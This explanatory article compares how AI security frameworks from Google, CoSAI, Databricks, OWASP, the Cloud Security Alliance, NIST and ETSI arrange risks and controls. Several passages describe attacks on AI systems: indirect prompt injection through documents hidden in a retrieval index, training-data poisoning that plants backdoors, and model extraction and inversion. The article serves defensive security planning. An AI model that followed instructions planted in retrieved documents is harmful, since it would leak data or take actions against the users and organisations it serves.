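# How AI security frameworks organise risks and controls

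## What does an AI security framework sort, and in what ways can it be arranged?

An AI security framework is a structured set of risks to AI systems, controls against those risks, or both. Standards bodies, government agencies, trade associations, volunteer projects and technology companies publish them. Security staff use them to plan defences, test systems and prepare for audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk, though that count covers many topics besides security, including fairness and environmental harm.

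Frameworks that cover the same attacks can look quite different because their publishers group the entries differently. One publisher groups them by the parts of the system, another by the kind of security work, and another by what an attacker does. A framework's arrangement is the principle used to group its entries. To understand the differences, a reader needs to know what an AI system consists of and what kind of thing the entries are.

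### The parts of an AI system

Security reviews become difficult when reviewers treat "the AI" as one component, according to the *AI Security Overview*, which opens the AI Exchange, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). An AI system today is ordinary software built around one or more models. Data passes through it when developers build the model and again whenever someone uses it.

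Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, defines most of the parts in plain terms. Developers first collect data from sources such as databases, websites and sensors, then clean, filter and label it to produce the training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until they capture patterns in that data. Because training costs so much, many organisations instead tune an existing model for their own task. Developers store the weights, first as checkpoints during training and later as a finished model in a repository.

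Use begins with serving, the machinery that makes the stored model available to applications. Take a company chatbot that answers staff questions from internal documents. The application receives a question, and an input filter checks it for malicious content. The system then does retrieval, which means searching an index for the passages that best match the question and adding them to the model's prompt. Somebody built this index earlier by collecting the documents, cutting them into chunks and storing the chunks in searchable form. The model writes an answer, an output filter checks it, and the application displays it. Some applications can also use tools, for example to send an email or change a record. A system that takes such actions without a person approving each one is an AI agent.

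When a system uses retrieval, the model reads the user's question along with documents the retriever selects, which the user doesn't see. An attacker who gets a document into the index can hide instructions in it for the model to follow. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

Few organisations run every part themselves. A customer of a hosted model leaves training, storage and serving to the supplier but remains responsible for the application, prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions. A company that runs somebody else's model on its own machines also has to check that the model file is genuine and keep the servers secure. A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data and the training process. A single product can combine all of these arrangements, so OWASP recommends recording responsibility for each component separately.

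### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls

Suppose somebody has added the personnel folder to the chatbot's index. The salary letters in it are an asset, meaning something worth protecting. The threat is that an employee asks about pay and the chatbot quotes a colleague's letter. This can happen because the index does not keep the original folder's access permissions, which is a vulnerability, or weakness in the system. OWASP describes this mismatch as frequent in retrieval systems. The risk combines the threat with its likelihood and the damage it would do. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm, such as checking the employee's permissions before the system fetches anything.

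These meanings largely follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of its definitions are wider than everyday usage. Assets include intangible things such as reputation, and threat sources include human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. The employee in the example could therefore be a threat source without meaning any harm.

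NIST defines risk in terms of likelihood and damage, which depend on who runs the system and for what purpose. The publisher of a general framework knows neither, so most entries that publishers label "risks" are threats in the strict sense. Even specialists use the terms loosely. OWASP, for example, writes that a threat "becomes a risk when it exploits one or more vulnerabilities", which leaves out likelihood. The difference rarely confuses anyone working within one framework, but it can when someone compares two.

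A list of risks describes events that people want to avoid, while a list of controls describes work that people can do. One control can address several risks, and one risk can need several controls. The permission check in the example stops the accidental leak and also hinders an insider who is deliberately probing the index. The accidental leak also calls for keeping the letters out of the index, filtering the output and logging what the system retrieved. An auditor can establish whether a control is in place, whereas a threat can be assessed but not completed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues encountered this difference when they linked their risks to other frameworks. They declined to mark discriminatory outcomes as equivalent to an international standard's requirement that organisations assess the impact of their systems, reasoning that the first is a harm and the second is something people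 do.

Eticas also argues that most taxonomies mix the levels within a single list, putting "dataset bias" (a way harm surfaces) beside "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause). Eticas has an interest in making this argument because it sells audits that rely on keeping the levels separate. The criticism is still fair, since a tester working from a mixed list cannot tell which entries to measure and which to fix.

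### The main arrangements

Four arrangements are common in AI security:

- By component or asset, where each heading names a part of the system or a thing worth protecting. Google's SAIF map does this with four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application.
- By security discipline, where each heading names an established area of work with its own staff and methods, such as identity management or logging. An example is the AI Controls Matrix, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, sets out 247 control objectives in 18 domains.
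- By attack, where each heading names something an adversary wants or does. The best-known case is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques from the US non-profit MITRE.
- By life-cycle stage, where each heading names a period in the system's existence. The European standards body ETSI follows this plan in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with 13 principles in five phases from design to end of life.

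The totals that publishers advertise are not comparable across these types. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is also arranged by attack, lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The Cloud Security Alliance's total of 247 counts controls rather than ways to attack, so it doesn't show that the Alliance was more thorough than Cisco.

Frameworks outside security use other groupings. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks, most of them on AI risk or governance in general, and found four organising principles: what can go wrong, the life-cycle stage, the origin of the risk, and the ethical commitment at stake. They conclude that "no single taxonomy serves all uses", since developers, policymakers and auditors each work in a different order. This is their judgement as practitioners about which frameworks suit which users,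 and they did not measure how well any of these users performed with any of the frameworks.

People who assess risk can start from threats, from assets and the impacts they fear, or from vulnerabilities. NIST warned in 2012 that this choice can "bias the results, causing some risks not to be identified", even though assessors in principle weigh the same factors wherever they start. It advised a second pass from a different starting point. NIST was writing about organisations' assessments of their own systems, not published lists, and it offered the warning as guidance without data. Still, anyone who works through a framework from the first heading to the last adopts its publisher's starting point.

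### What a classification has to do

Computer security researchers faced the same problem earlier. Drawing on nearly a decade of internet incident reports, Howard and Longstaff (1998) said in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* that the categories of a satisfactory classification should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Anyone can test the first four by checking that every item fits exactly one category and that two people working separately would classify it the same way. They expected any real scheme to fall short in some respect, particularly with information as imprecise as incident reports.

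Theft of a model's weights is hard to place in a single-level list. An attacker can break into the server that runs the model and copy the weights, or take them from the developers' machines before release. An attacker can also send the model many questions and train a copy on its answers. This produces an imitation rather than the weights themselves, so people may disagree about whether it is the same item. In a list by component, theft could go under storage, serving or the model. In a list by life-cycle stage, it belongs under both development and deployment. In a list by discipline, it could go under access management or the monitoring of unusual use. Its place is also unclear in a list by attack, because the heading may name the attacker's aim (theft) or the method (intrusion, repeated questions).

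*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine domains. It puts "Oracle/Extraction Attacks" under adversarial inputs and "Model Extraction/Theft" under intellectual property. These categories overlap because the taxonomy combines three principles: life-cycle stage, the part of the organisation concerned, and the type of loss. An engineer who notices a strange run of queries will reasonably turn to the adversarial domain, and a company lawyer to the intellectual property domain.

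Huwyler also reports that all 133 incidents in a 2025 sample fit into the scheme, which is evidence that it meets the requirement for every item to have a place. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 81 of the incidents went into one broad domain, misuse, and a broad enough category can include almost anything. Huwyler reports no trial in which a second person classified the same incidents, so the result does not show whether two people would agree.

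When an item fits more than one category, a publisher can enter it twice, but this inflates the count and means keeping two texts consistent. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen object to using ATLAS to classify vulnerabilities because one weakness can enable several attacks, so classifiers must either duplicate it or choose arbitrarily. They acknowledge that MITRE built ATLAS to describe attacks. A publisher can also set a rule of precedence, such as always filing by what the attacker takes. Each item then has one place, but readers need to know the rule to find it.

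Facets are usually a better way out. A facet is one of several independent labels on the same entry, so that a reader can sort the list in more than one way. OWASP treats loss of the model's confidentiality like this:

| Asset and loss | Where the attacker gets in | Stage | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, confidentiality | Ordinary use: sending inputs and reading outputs | Runtime | Model exfiltration |
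| Model, confidentiality | Break-in to the deployed model | Runtime | Direct runtime model leak |
| Model, confidentiality | Engineering environment | Development | Direct development-time model leak |

Readers concerned with the model can find all three threats together, and those securing the development environment can pick out the one that matters there. The split also helps with choosing controls, because limiting queries slows an attacker who is harvesting answers but does nothing against one who is copying a file.

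Classifying by several facets at once is older than AI security. Howard and Longstaff discuss a 1994 scheme in which Landwehr and colleagues labelled each software flaw by how it arose, when it entered the software's life cycle, and where in the system it sat. Howard and Longstaff thought the scheme ambitious but still ambiguous. Several of its terms had no agreed definition, and a real attack usually combines several methods, so it fits several categories whatever the labels are. Using facets removes the need to choose between organising principles, but it doesn't make the values within each facet clearer.

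Pispa and Halunen's own proposal has that limit. They give every vulnerability three labels: the life-cycle phase it affects, the qualities it compromises (accuracy, privacy, safety and so on), and its effect on a seven-step scale. For an attack in which altered road signs mislead a self-driving car, the phase is clearly deployment and the qualities are accuracy and safety. The effect is harder to judge, and two careful people could easily record different values. Pispa and Halunen choose undirected misbehaviour, but add that the same method would rank a step higher if it made the car read a speed limit as a stop sign. They also number the scale from one in some passages and from zero in others, so "level 3" means an unavailable system in one place and an erratic one in another.

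Many publishers keep one main order and add facets to it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues group risks by what can go wrong and tag each one with a life-cycle stage. CybersecTools' *Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix*, a directory entry on an earlier version of the matrix, lists five further ways the Alliance analyses each control, including ownership, life-cycle relevance and threat category. The main order still matters a lot because it determines which entries readers see together.

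### Arrangement and scope

A framework's scope is what its publisher sets out to include, and its arrangement is where the included entries go. The two are easy to confuse because a reader who doesn't find an entry where they expect it can't tell from that alone whether the publisher left it out or put it elsewhere.

ETSI states at the start that it covers AI systems that incorporate deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. OWASP's AI Exchange covers every kind of AI, including rule-based systems, but only threats against AI-specific assets. OWASP leaves the protection of an ordinary user database to other guides, so regrouping the entries would not add it.

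Arrangement can also make a framework appear to have a gap where there is none. Assets need protection in every phase, but ETSI lists its principle "Identify, track and protect the assets" under development. The single principle under deployment concerns communication with users, so a reader who checks only that heading could wrongly conclude that ETSI overlooked asset protection.

Comparisons of coverage, the share of a stated list that a framework addresses, often fail to separate what a framework includes from how it arranges it. Huwyler claims an advantage over ATLAS and over OWASP's separate top-ten list for language models because the nine domains bring together security, privacy, fairness and reliability. By Huwyler's own account, however, ATLAS concentrates on malicious attacks and the top ten deals only with language models. The advantage comes from wider scope, and it would remain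 if Huwyler had sorted the same threats by component. A list of threats can also include accidents, as NIST's does by including errors and equipment failures.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues handle the distinction more carefully. They checked their taxonomy against the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI and found that it covers seven directly and four partially, with a gap at intellectual property. They cover one part of that area, the leaking of proprietary information, under privacy. They deliberately leave out copyright and patents because an audit of a system cannot measure them.

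## How do frameworks arranged by system component or asset work?

Some of these frameworks attach risks and controls to the components of a typical AI system, and others to its assets. The two overlap, but one component can hold several assets. For example, a storage server may contain both training data and a finished model, and an attacker may want to alter the data but copy the model. Google and Databricks, a company that sells a platform for managing data and building AI, list components. OWASP's AI Exchange lists assets, along with the harm each could suffer and how an attacker could gain access.

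### Google's SAIF map

Google splits the map's four areas into 12 components:

| Area | Components |
|---|---|
| Data | Data sources; data filtering and processing; training data |
| Infrastructure | Model frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; data and model storage; model serving |
| Model | The model; input handling; output handling |
| Application | The application; agents and other services that it calls |

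Data has its own area because training data helps determine what an AI system does, as code does in ordinary software. Someone who changes the data can therefore change the system without editing the program. Other placements are less obvious. Google counts training as infrastructure, along with the software libraries that define a model's structure and run it. It puts input and output filters under the model, although a company that only uses somebody else's model can build filters too.

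Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an interactive tour, covers 15 risks and highlights components for each one under three labels. "Introduced" marks components where people, processes or systems could bring the risk in, "exposed" marks those where somebody could notice or encounter it, and "mitigated" marks those where an organisation can act against it.

In data poisoning, for example, an attacker alters the data used to train or retrain a model. The attacker may want to make the model worse, skew its answers or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Google marks the risk as introduced throughout the data's life. An outsider can edit a public website before developers collect its text, and an insider can change stored files or submit poisoned examples for tuning. Developers may notice the problem while filtering the data or while training and evaluating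 the model. Otherwise it surfaces in the finished model as inaccurate results or malicious output. Google places mitigation early in development, when developers can clean the data, restrict access to it and check it for tampering.

Google's companion list, *Risks*, records who can act against each risk. It distinguishes model creators, who train or develop models, from model consumers, who build products with them. It assigns four risks, including data poisoning, to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. Users may be the first to see a problem that only the developers could have prevented. For example, a company whose chatbot runs on a hosted model can report strange answers, but it depends on the supplier to deal with poisoned training data.

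Google's *Controls* follows the same four areas. Five controls apply to data poisoning, but only one, cleaning the training data, appears under the data heading. The other four are under infrastructure: keeping an inventory of data and models, limiting access to them, verifying their integrity, and using development tools with secure default settings. Engineers need to follow the links between risks and controls as well as the headings, because those who read only the data controls would miss the rest.

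The map also depends on the kind of system Google had in mind. None of the 12 components is a retrieval index, and the data components concern training. Suppose somebody adds a document with a false holiday policy to the company chatbot's index. Google's definition of data poisoning excludes this attack, despite its similar effect, because it covers only data used in training or retraining. Google would class the attack as prompt injection if the document contained hidden instructions, but a document that is merely false has no obvious place on the map.

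### The Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map

Google's lists contain at least one mismatch. *Risks* lists only model creators as able to mitigate excessive data handling, which means keeping or using more user data than policy allows. But *Controls* lists two measures against it, and model consumers can carry out both. Such mismatches are hard to avoid when people maintain the same links in two places.

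According to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), Google gave the data behind its framework, including the map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in September 2025. CoSAI is an industry group with more than 40 partners that operates under OASIS Open, a standards consortium. It publishes the map, now called the CoSAI Risk Map, in a public code repository, with separate, linked files for components, risks, controls and personas. Because the links are data, maintainers can use software to look for mismatches, which makes the new version easier to maintain than the original.

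A persona is a type of actor with its own responsibilities. Google had two, the model creator and the model consumer. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) lists eight:

| Persona | Whom it describes |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Those who develop, train, evaluate and tune models |
| Data provider | Those who supply data for training, evaluation or use |
| AI platform provider | Those who supply computing resources and platform services |
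| AI model serving | Those who run the environment in which models answer requests |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Those who supply the tools for building and running agents |
| Application developer | Those who build models into products |
| AI system governance | Those who set security objectives and enforce compliance |
| AI system user | Those who use AI applications without developing or deploying the AI |

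The longer list separates roles that Google's term "model consumer" groups together. In the company that runs the chatbot, the application team, the compliance staff and the employees asking questions are all model consumers, but they can do quite different things about a leak. An organisation can also have several personas, so the company is a data provider as well if it supplies its own documents to the chatbot.

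The eight personas are the clearest published measure of the Risk Map's present size. OASIS Open said the coalition would update and expand the map continuously, so counts of its other entries apply only to a particular version. A special interest group now manages the map, according to CoSAI's review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026). CoSAI has also publicised a four-phase method for using the map, written by Omar Santos, co-chair of CoSAI's governing board. The method starts with a risk assessment for each persona and extends to building security checks into software development.

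### The Databricks framework

Databricks says that it wrote its AI Security Framework mostly for customers of its own platform. It based the list of risks on their questions, security reviews of their systems, workshops and surveys. Version 2.0 sorts the risks under 12 components, which it groups into four stages:

| Stage | Components, with the number of risks in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Data operations | Raw data (11); data preparation (4); datasets (3); catalogue and governance (2) | 20 |
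| Model operations | Algorithms (4); evaluation (3); model building (4); model management (4) | 15 |
| Deployment and serving | Requests to the model (13); responses from the model (6) | 19 |
| Operations and platform | Machine learning operations (1); platform security (7) | 8 |

The total rose from 55 risks in the previous version to 62. Databricks had revised the framework to cover what it calls compound AI systems, which combine models with other tools and data sources. The company's chatbot is one, because it connects a model to a searchable collection of documents. Databricks noted that such systems need extra mechanisms to manage several steps and keep track of context, and that this gives attackers more targets. It later added a component for AI agents to the framework.

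Databricks divides the handling of data more finely than Google does, so it spreads data poisoning across several entries. Google has one entry and traces it across components, while Databricks mentions poisoned or tampered data under raw data, third-party datasets, finished datasets and evaluation. Each Databricks entry has its own controls. For a compromised third-party dataset, these include quality checks, tracing the data to its original source and recording which models were trained on it. An engineer who prepares data can work from a short list that fits the job, but someone assessing poisoning as a whole has to combine several entries.

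The 62 entries have only 59 different names, because ineffective storage and encryption, model inversion, and discovery of a model's ontology each appear twice. The repeats can be useful, since raw data and finished datasets may sit in different stores that both need encryption. But they also mean that the total depends partly on how Databricks divided the system into components.

Databricks also records which kinds of AI deployment each risk affects, such as a model with retrieval, a fine-tuned model or one from an outside supplier. It labels each control by whether it is ready to use, needs configuration or requires the customer to build something. These labels, and the links to product instructions, are most useful to people who already use the platform. Databricks says the controls apply elsewhere too, but other readers have to adapt them to their own tools.

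Several headings on the component list are closer to security disciplines than to parts of a system. A data catalogue and a computing platform are pieces of software, but most of the entries under them don't name a part of the system. Under platform security, Databricks lists a lack of vulnerability management, penetration testing, incident response and compliance. It also lists poor software development practices and unauthorised privileged access. These entries all describe how well an organisation does its security work, wherever in the system that work takes place.

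Most of the risks in Databricks' operations and platform stage are also missing controls rather than threats. Five of the eight have names that begin with "Lack of", as do 13 of the 62 risks in the whole framework. A company can easily turn these entries into a list of tasks, but they don't describe attacks whose likelihood it could estimate. Their placement can also mislead. Databricks lists the lack of an incident response plan under one component, but it affects all 12, because a company without a plan will also handle poisoned data and stolen models badly.

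Databricks excludes some attacks from version 2.0, including evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. Google's map includes evasion. Databricks could have put evasion under its component for requests to the model, so the two frameworks differ here in scope.

### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP organises its overview of threats by where an attacker can reach the system (the attack surface) and what harm follows (the impact). The three attack surfaces are the development environment, ordinary use of the model, and the running system when the attacker doesn't go through the model's inputs. The six impacts include leaks of the training data, the model, and the input or augmentation data. Augmentation data is whatever the application adds to a user's question, such as retrieved passages or standing instructions. The other three impacts are manipulated model behaviour,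 an unavailable model, and harm to assets that are not specific to AI.

Combining the two sets gives a grid, with the main threats placed as follows:

| Impact | During development | Through use of the model | Other attacks on the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated behaviour | Data poisoning; tampering with the model, directly or through a supplier | Direct and indirect prompt injection; evasion | Tampering with the deployed model; altering augmentation data |
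| Leaked training data | Theft from the development environment | Disclosure in answers; model inversion; membership inference | |
| Leaked model | Theft from the development environment | Copying the model by harvesting its answers | Theft from the running system |
| Leaked input or augmentation data | | Disclosure in answers | Theft of prompts or augmentation data |
| Unavailable model | | Exhausting the system's resources | |
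| Harm to other assets | Generic security threats | | Generic security threats; attack code in the model's output |

In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data by repeatedly querying the model, and in membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

Unlike Google's map, the grid has a place for the false holiday policy. Somebody who breaks into the index and plants the document alters augmentation data in the running system. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes the effect as very similar to data poisoning, and the two threats appear in the same row. They are in different columns, which is useful because different teams usually look after the training data and the live index.

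An attack may exist even where the grid has an empty cell. OWASP lists only resource exhaustion as a threat to availability, but an attacker could also poison a model until it became useless. Google lists worse performance as one aim of data poisoning, whereas the grid shows poisoning only under manipulated behaviour. A single attack can also involve more than one cell. OWASP describes an intruder who steals a model from the development environment, experiments on the copy in private, and then uses the most effective inputs against the live system.

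OWASP groups its controls separately from the threats, by the kind of action they involve:

- Manage: extend the organisation's governance, supplier checks and existing security measures to cover AI.
- Build resilient models: train and adapt models so that they withstand manipulation.
- Watch: filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and monitor its use.
- Limit: reduce the sensitive data a model can reach and the damage it can do when it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

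These groups contain more than 50 controls, and a further table links them to individual threats. The grouping also partly indicates who does the work. OWASP assigns the work of making models resilient, and usually the filtering, to data and model engineers. Measures such as encryption and access control are familiar to any security team. Organisations that do not train their own models mostly need these familiar controls.

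The AI Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets, so the same technique can fall inside or outside its scope. It excludes breaking into an AI application's customer database but includes breaking into the application's augmentation data to change the model's answers, because that has a consequence specific to AI. Even then, OWASP concentrates on that consequence and leaves the details of the break-in to other guides. The last row of the grid therefore consists largely of references to outside material, some of which readers can find through OpenCRE, a catalogue that connects security standards.

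The rule keeps the AI Exchange from repeating decades of general security advice, but it also means that the guide alone is not enough to secure a whole system. OWASP acknowledges this and describes the guide as an extension of an existing security programme. Google makes a similar assumption when it tells readers to begin with ordinary protection for the machines and networks that train, store and serve models. A large company probably has such a programme, but a small one that starts with an AI framework may not realise how much general security guidance it still needs.

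### Strengths of the arrangement

A component-based framework lets engineers place a risk on the system diagrams they already draw, then see which team runs the affected part and what connects to it. They can also set aside entries by component, as when a company that uses a hosted model skips those on training. OWASP adds that the company should still turn the relevant controls into requirements for the supplier and check the evidence it receives.

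The arrangement also draws attention to assets that a conventional security review might overlook. A retrieval system usually makes documents searchable by converting each passage into a long series of numbers called an embedding. The OWASP AI Exchange reports that researchers have recovered about 50 to 70% of the words from embeddings of sentences, and up to 92% of short texts exactly. Staff may still regard stolen embeddings as harmless because nobody can read them directly. If a company's index of embeddings included salary letters, a thief who copied only the embeddings might learn what colleagues earn. A company that lists the index as a separate asset is more likely to give it the same protection as the letters.

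These advantages follow from how the frameworks work, but there is little evidence that they improve security. Databricks says its guidelines help customers build safer and more functional systems, though it cites its experience rather than measured results.

### Do lists of parts neglect interfaces?

Checking a system part by part can miss faults that lie between the parts. In the salary leak, the index returns the most relevant passages and the model summarises them accurately, but the permissions were lost when the files were copied from the folder to the index.

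Prompt injection raises the same difficulty. Google notes that it remains possible even when every component connected to the model is secure, because the model can confuse instructions with data. OWASP describes a leak that requires text from an attacker, access to sensitive documents, and a way to send information out. The company chatbot might have all three if outsiders can submit documents to its index and its answers can include web links. A reviewer who approved these features one at a time could miss the danger, because none of them is a fault by itself.

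CoSAI describes a similar problem between organisations. When an application depends on separate suppliers for the model, the cloud platform and the agent software, each contract covers only that supplier's part, and handoffs fail because nobody oversees the whole. CoSAI gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and the salary leak shows that it can happen even inside one company.

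Google's tracing of risks is a good reply to part of this objection, because it shows that a framework can use components as headings and still follow a risk from one to another. Evasion, for example, appears while people are using the model, but Google places the remedy in training, tuning and evaluation. A plain list of components would probably put evasion under the model and leave readers to work out where it appears and where to fix it. Google also has an entry for insecure integrated components, which covers harmful material passing in either direction between a model and the software around it.

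The tracing helps less with the salary letters. For the disclosure of sensitive data, Google's tour recommends filtering the model's output, testing the model, and removing or labelling sensitive material before training, but it does not mention the permission check that would stop this leak. Google has a control that limits users to the resources they may access, but Google links that control to overloading and copying the model rather than to disclosure. Its controls on agent permissions are more relevant, though a reader with a simple question-answering chatbot might not think to look there. The OWASP AI Exchange, in its entry on leaks of input data, tells readers to apply the user's access rights to retrieval.

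Tracing a risk in this way shows which components it touches, but not what should pass between them, because that depends on the particular system. OWASP advises organisations to draw how data, instructions and actions flow through their own system, list what is present at each step, and give every item an owner. Such a drawing would show that documents are copied from the personnel folder to the index, so that somebody can question it.

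CoSAI tries to close the gaps by making exactly one party accountable for each component. In its example, prompt injection makes a customer chatbot reveal personal information from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider must limit the damage by isolating customers from one another. The application developer must check inputs and limit what the chatbot can access, while the organisation that deploys it must classify the data and plan for incidents.

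This makes it harder for each party to blame the others, and it shows how one attack can require four different repairs. But two owners can each do their own job and still make incompatible assumptions about the other's. Clean boundaries are hard to draw even in CoSAI's own list, which gives the agent platform provider primary responsibility for safe tool use and the application developer a supporting role in the same work. The governance persona can resolve such disputes if an organisation appoints somebody to the role and lets that person see the whole system.

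### Do they neglect organisation-wide work?

Staff training, incident response and compliance have no natural place on a system diagram. All three publishers include such work, but they had to go beyond a list of system parts to do so. Databricks turned some of it into components. OWASP has general governance controls that apply to every threat. Google added eight assurance and governance controls to the 16 in its four areas, and it links seven of the eight to every risk on the map. For the eighth, educating users, it says the relevant risks will vary.

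These frameworks therefore don't entirely neglect these functions, but they cover them in little detail. In its entry for incident response, Google tells readers to manage the response to AI security and privacy incidents, and it applies this control to all 15 risks. That is correct, but the entry doesn't explain who should decide to shut down the chatbot, what evidence to keep or how to restore a clean index. Linking the control to every risk also doesn't help readers set priorities. The map helps an engineer decide where to put an input filter, but it gives an incident manager little guidance beyond the need to respond to incidents.

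*Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) goes further and questions whether the system is the right starting point, because it treats the use of an AI system as the main determinant of its possible risks. On this view, people can interpret even a weakness inherent in a model only in the context of its use. A chatbot that invents an answer about canteen opening hours causes little trouble, but one built from the same components could do serious harm by inventing an answer about a medicine. Any general diagram is therefore limited in what it can show an organisation about its risks, although it can still help the organisation find where to put controls.

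## How do frameworks arranged by security discipline work?

Frameworks arranged by security discipline start with organisation-wide work, which component-based frameworks have to add to a system diagram. They group controls under jobs that organisations did long before they used AI, such as managing access, keeping logs and preparing for emergencies. Most of the controls come from older catalogues for computer systems in general, and the publishers add controls or explanations where AI changes something. The main examples come from the Cloud Security Alliance, which extended its cloud computing catalogue, and NIST, which is adapting two of its general frameworks.

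### The catalogues behind them

A control catalogue is a numbered list of controls that organisations can select from and auditors can check. US federal agencies use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Most of its 20 control families match a discipline, such as access control, incident response or contingency planning. A control's code gives its family and number, so AC-06 is the sixth control in the access control family. Some controls have additions called enhancements, which are numbered in brackets. For example, SC-07(10) adds protection against data theft to the basic control on network boundaries. The catalogue covers accidents as well as attacks, so an AI framework that builds on it also covers both.

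The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27002, a guide to security controls from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2013 edition had 114 controls in 14 domains, including access control, cryptography and supplier relationships. The 2022 edition replaced the domains with four themes: organisational, people, physical and technological. It also cut the number of controls to 93, mainly by merging overlapping ones, although it added 11 new ones.

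Four themes are too broad to help a specialist find much, so every control also has five attributes, which work as facets. Logging, for instance, is in the technological theme. Three of its attributes show that it detects problems rather than preventing them, protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, and belongs to the "detect" stage of security work. The other two place it in the operational capability of event management and in the areas of protection and defence.

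The operational capabilities attribute has 15 values, among them identity and access management, continuity, and supplier relationships. These are close to the old domains, so an access manager can still filter the list for relevant controls. The editors changed the main order of the controls but kept the disciplines as an attribute. Because organisations had written policies and audit records around the old numbers, the editors had to supply tables linking the two editions.

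### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance made less of a break with its earlier work. Its AI Controls Matrix keeps the structure of its Cloud Controls Matrix, and version 1.1 (2026) has 18 domains:

| Domain | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| Audit and Assurance | Independent checks on security |
| Application and Interface Security | Safe design and testing of software and its connections |
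| Business Continuity Management and Operational Resilience | Backups, and keeping services running during a disruption |
| Change Control and Configuration Management | Approving and recording changes to systems |
| Cryptography, Encryption and Key Management | Encrypting data and looking after the keys |
| Datacenter Security | Buildings and equipment |
| Data Security and Privacy Lifecycle Management | Handling data from collection to deletion |
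| Governance, Risk and Compliance | Policies, decisions about risk, and legal duties |
| Human Resources | Screening, training and departing staff |
| Identity and Access Management | What each person or program may use |
| Interoperability and Portability | Moving data and services between suppliers |
| Infrastructure Security | Servers and networks |
| Logging and Monitoring | Recording activity and watching for problems |
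| Model Security | Protecting AI models |
| Security Incident Management, E-Discovery and Cloud Forensics | Responding to incidents and preserving evidence |
| Supply Chain Management, Transparency and Accountability | Suppliers and the division of responsibility |
| Threat and Vulnerability Management | Finding and repairing weaknesses |
| Universal Endpoint Management | Laptops, phones and other devices |

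Model Security is the only domain that is not in the cloud matrix. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it has 13 controls and dates from the first version of the AI matrix in 2025. Its controls cover issues such as poisoned models, unauthorised access and the protection of weights. The infrastructure domain has a shorter name than in the cloud matrix but the same controls. A company that already applies the cloud matrix can therefore keep that work and extend it to its AI systems.

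Model Security also differs from the other headings because it names a component rather than a discipline. Many organisations have an identity team and a continuity manager, but fewer have staff whose established job is to secure models. Databricks had the opposite problem when it put incident response and penetration testing in a list of components. Both publishers made a heading for material that did not fit their main arrangement.

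*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists the possible values of the matrix's five facets. One control, MDS-13, covers secure model serialisation. Serialisation means saving a model as a file that other software can load. Some file formats can also carry program code, so a company that loads a file from a stranger may run an attacker's code along with the model. The last column below shows one reasonable way to label this control, although the Alliance's own spreadsheet may differ on some points.

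| Facet | Possible values | Reasonable labels for MDS-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific; AI and cloud; cloud-specific | AI-specific |
| Ownership | Cloud service, model, orchestrated service or application provider | Model provider, and anyone who loads the file |
| Architecture | Physical; network; compute; storage; application; data | Storage and application |
| Life cycle | Preparation; development; evaluation and validation; deployment; delivery; retirement | Development and deployment |
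| Threat | Data poisoning; model manipulation; model theft; disclosure of sensitive data; denial of service; service failures; insecure apps or plugins; insecure supply chains; loss of governance or compliance | Insecure supply chains and model manipulation |

With these labels, an engineer can find everything that concerns storage, and a project manager can list what has to happen before deployment. The label for control type is particularly useful to a company that has already applied the cloud matrix, because it separates the controls that are new for AI from those the company should already have.

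The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides the work of security among five roles. A cloud service provider supplies the machines, and a model provider develops, trains and distributes models. An orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a business's systems and governs their use. An application provider builds the product that people use, and an AI customer uses AI services, platforms or applications. Each role has its own guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls.

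The company with the staff chatbot would be an application provider because it built the chatbot, and an AI customer because it rents the model. If it fine-tuned its own model, it would become a model provider too. Unlike CoSAI, the Alliance has no separate role for data suppliers. That makes little difference to this company, which owns the documents in its index, but it would matter more to a company that bought its documents from a publisher.

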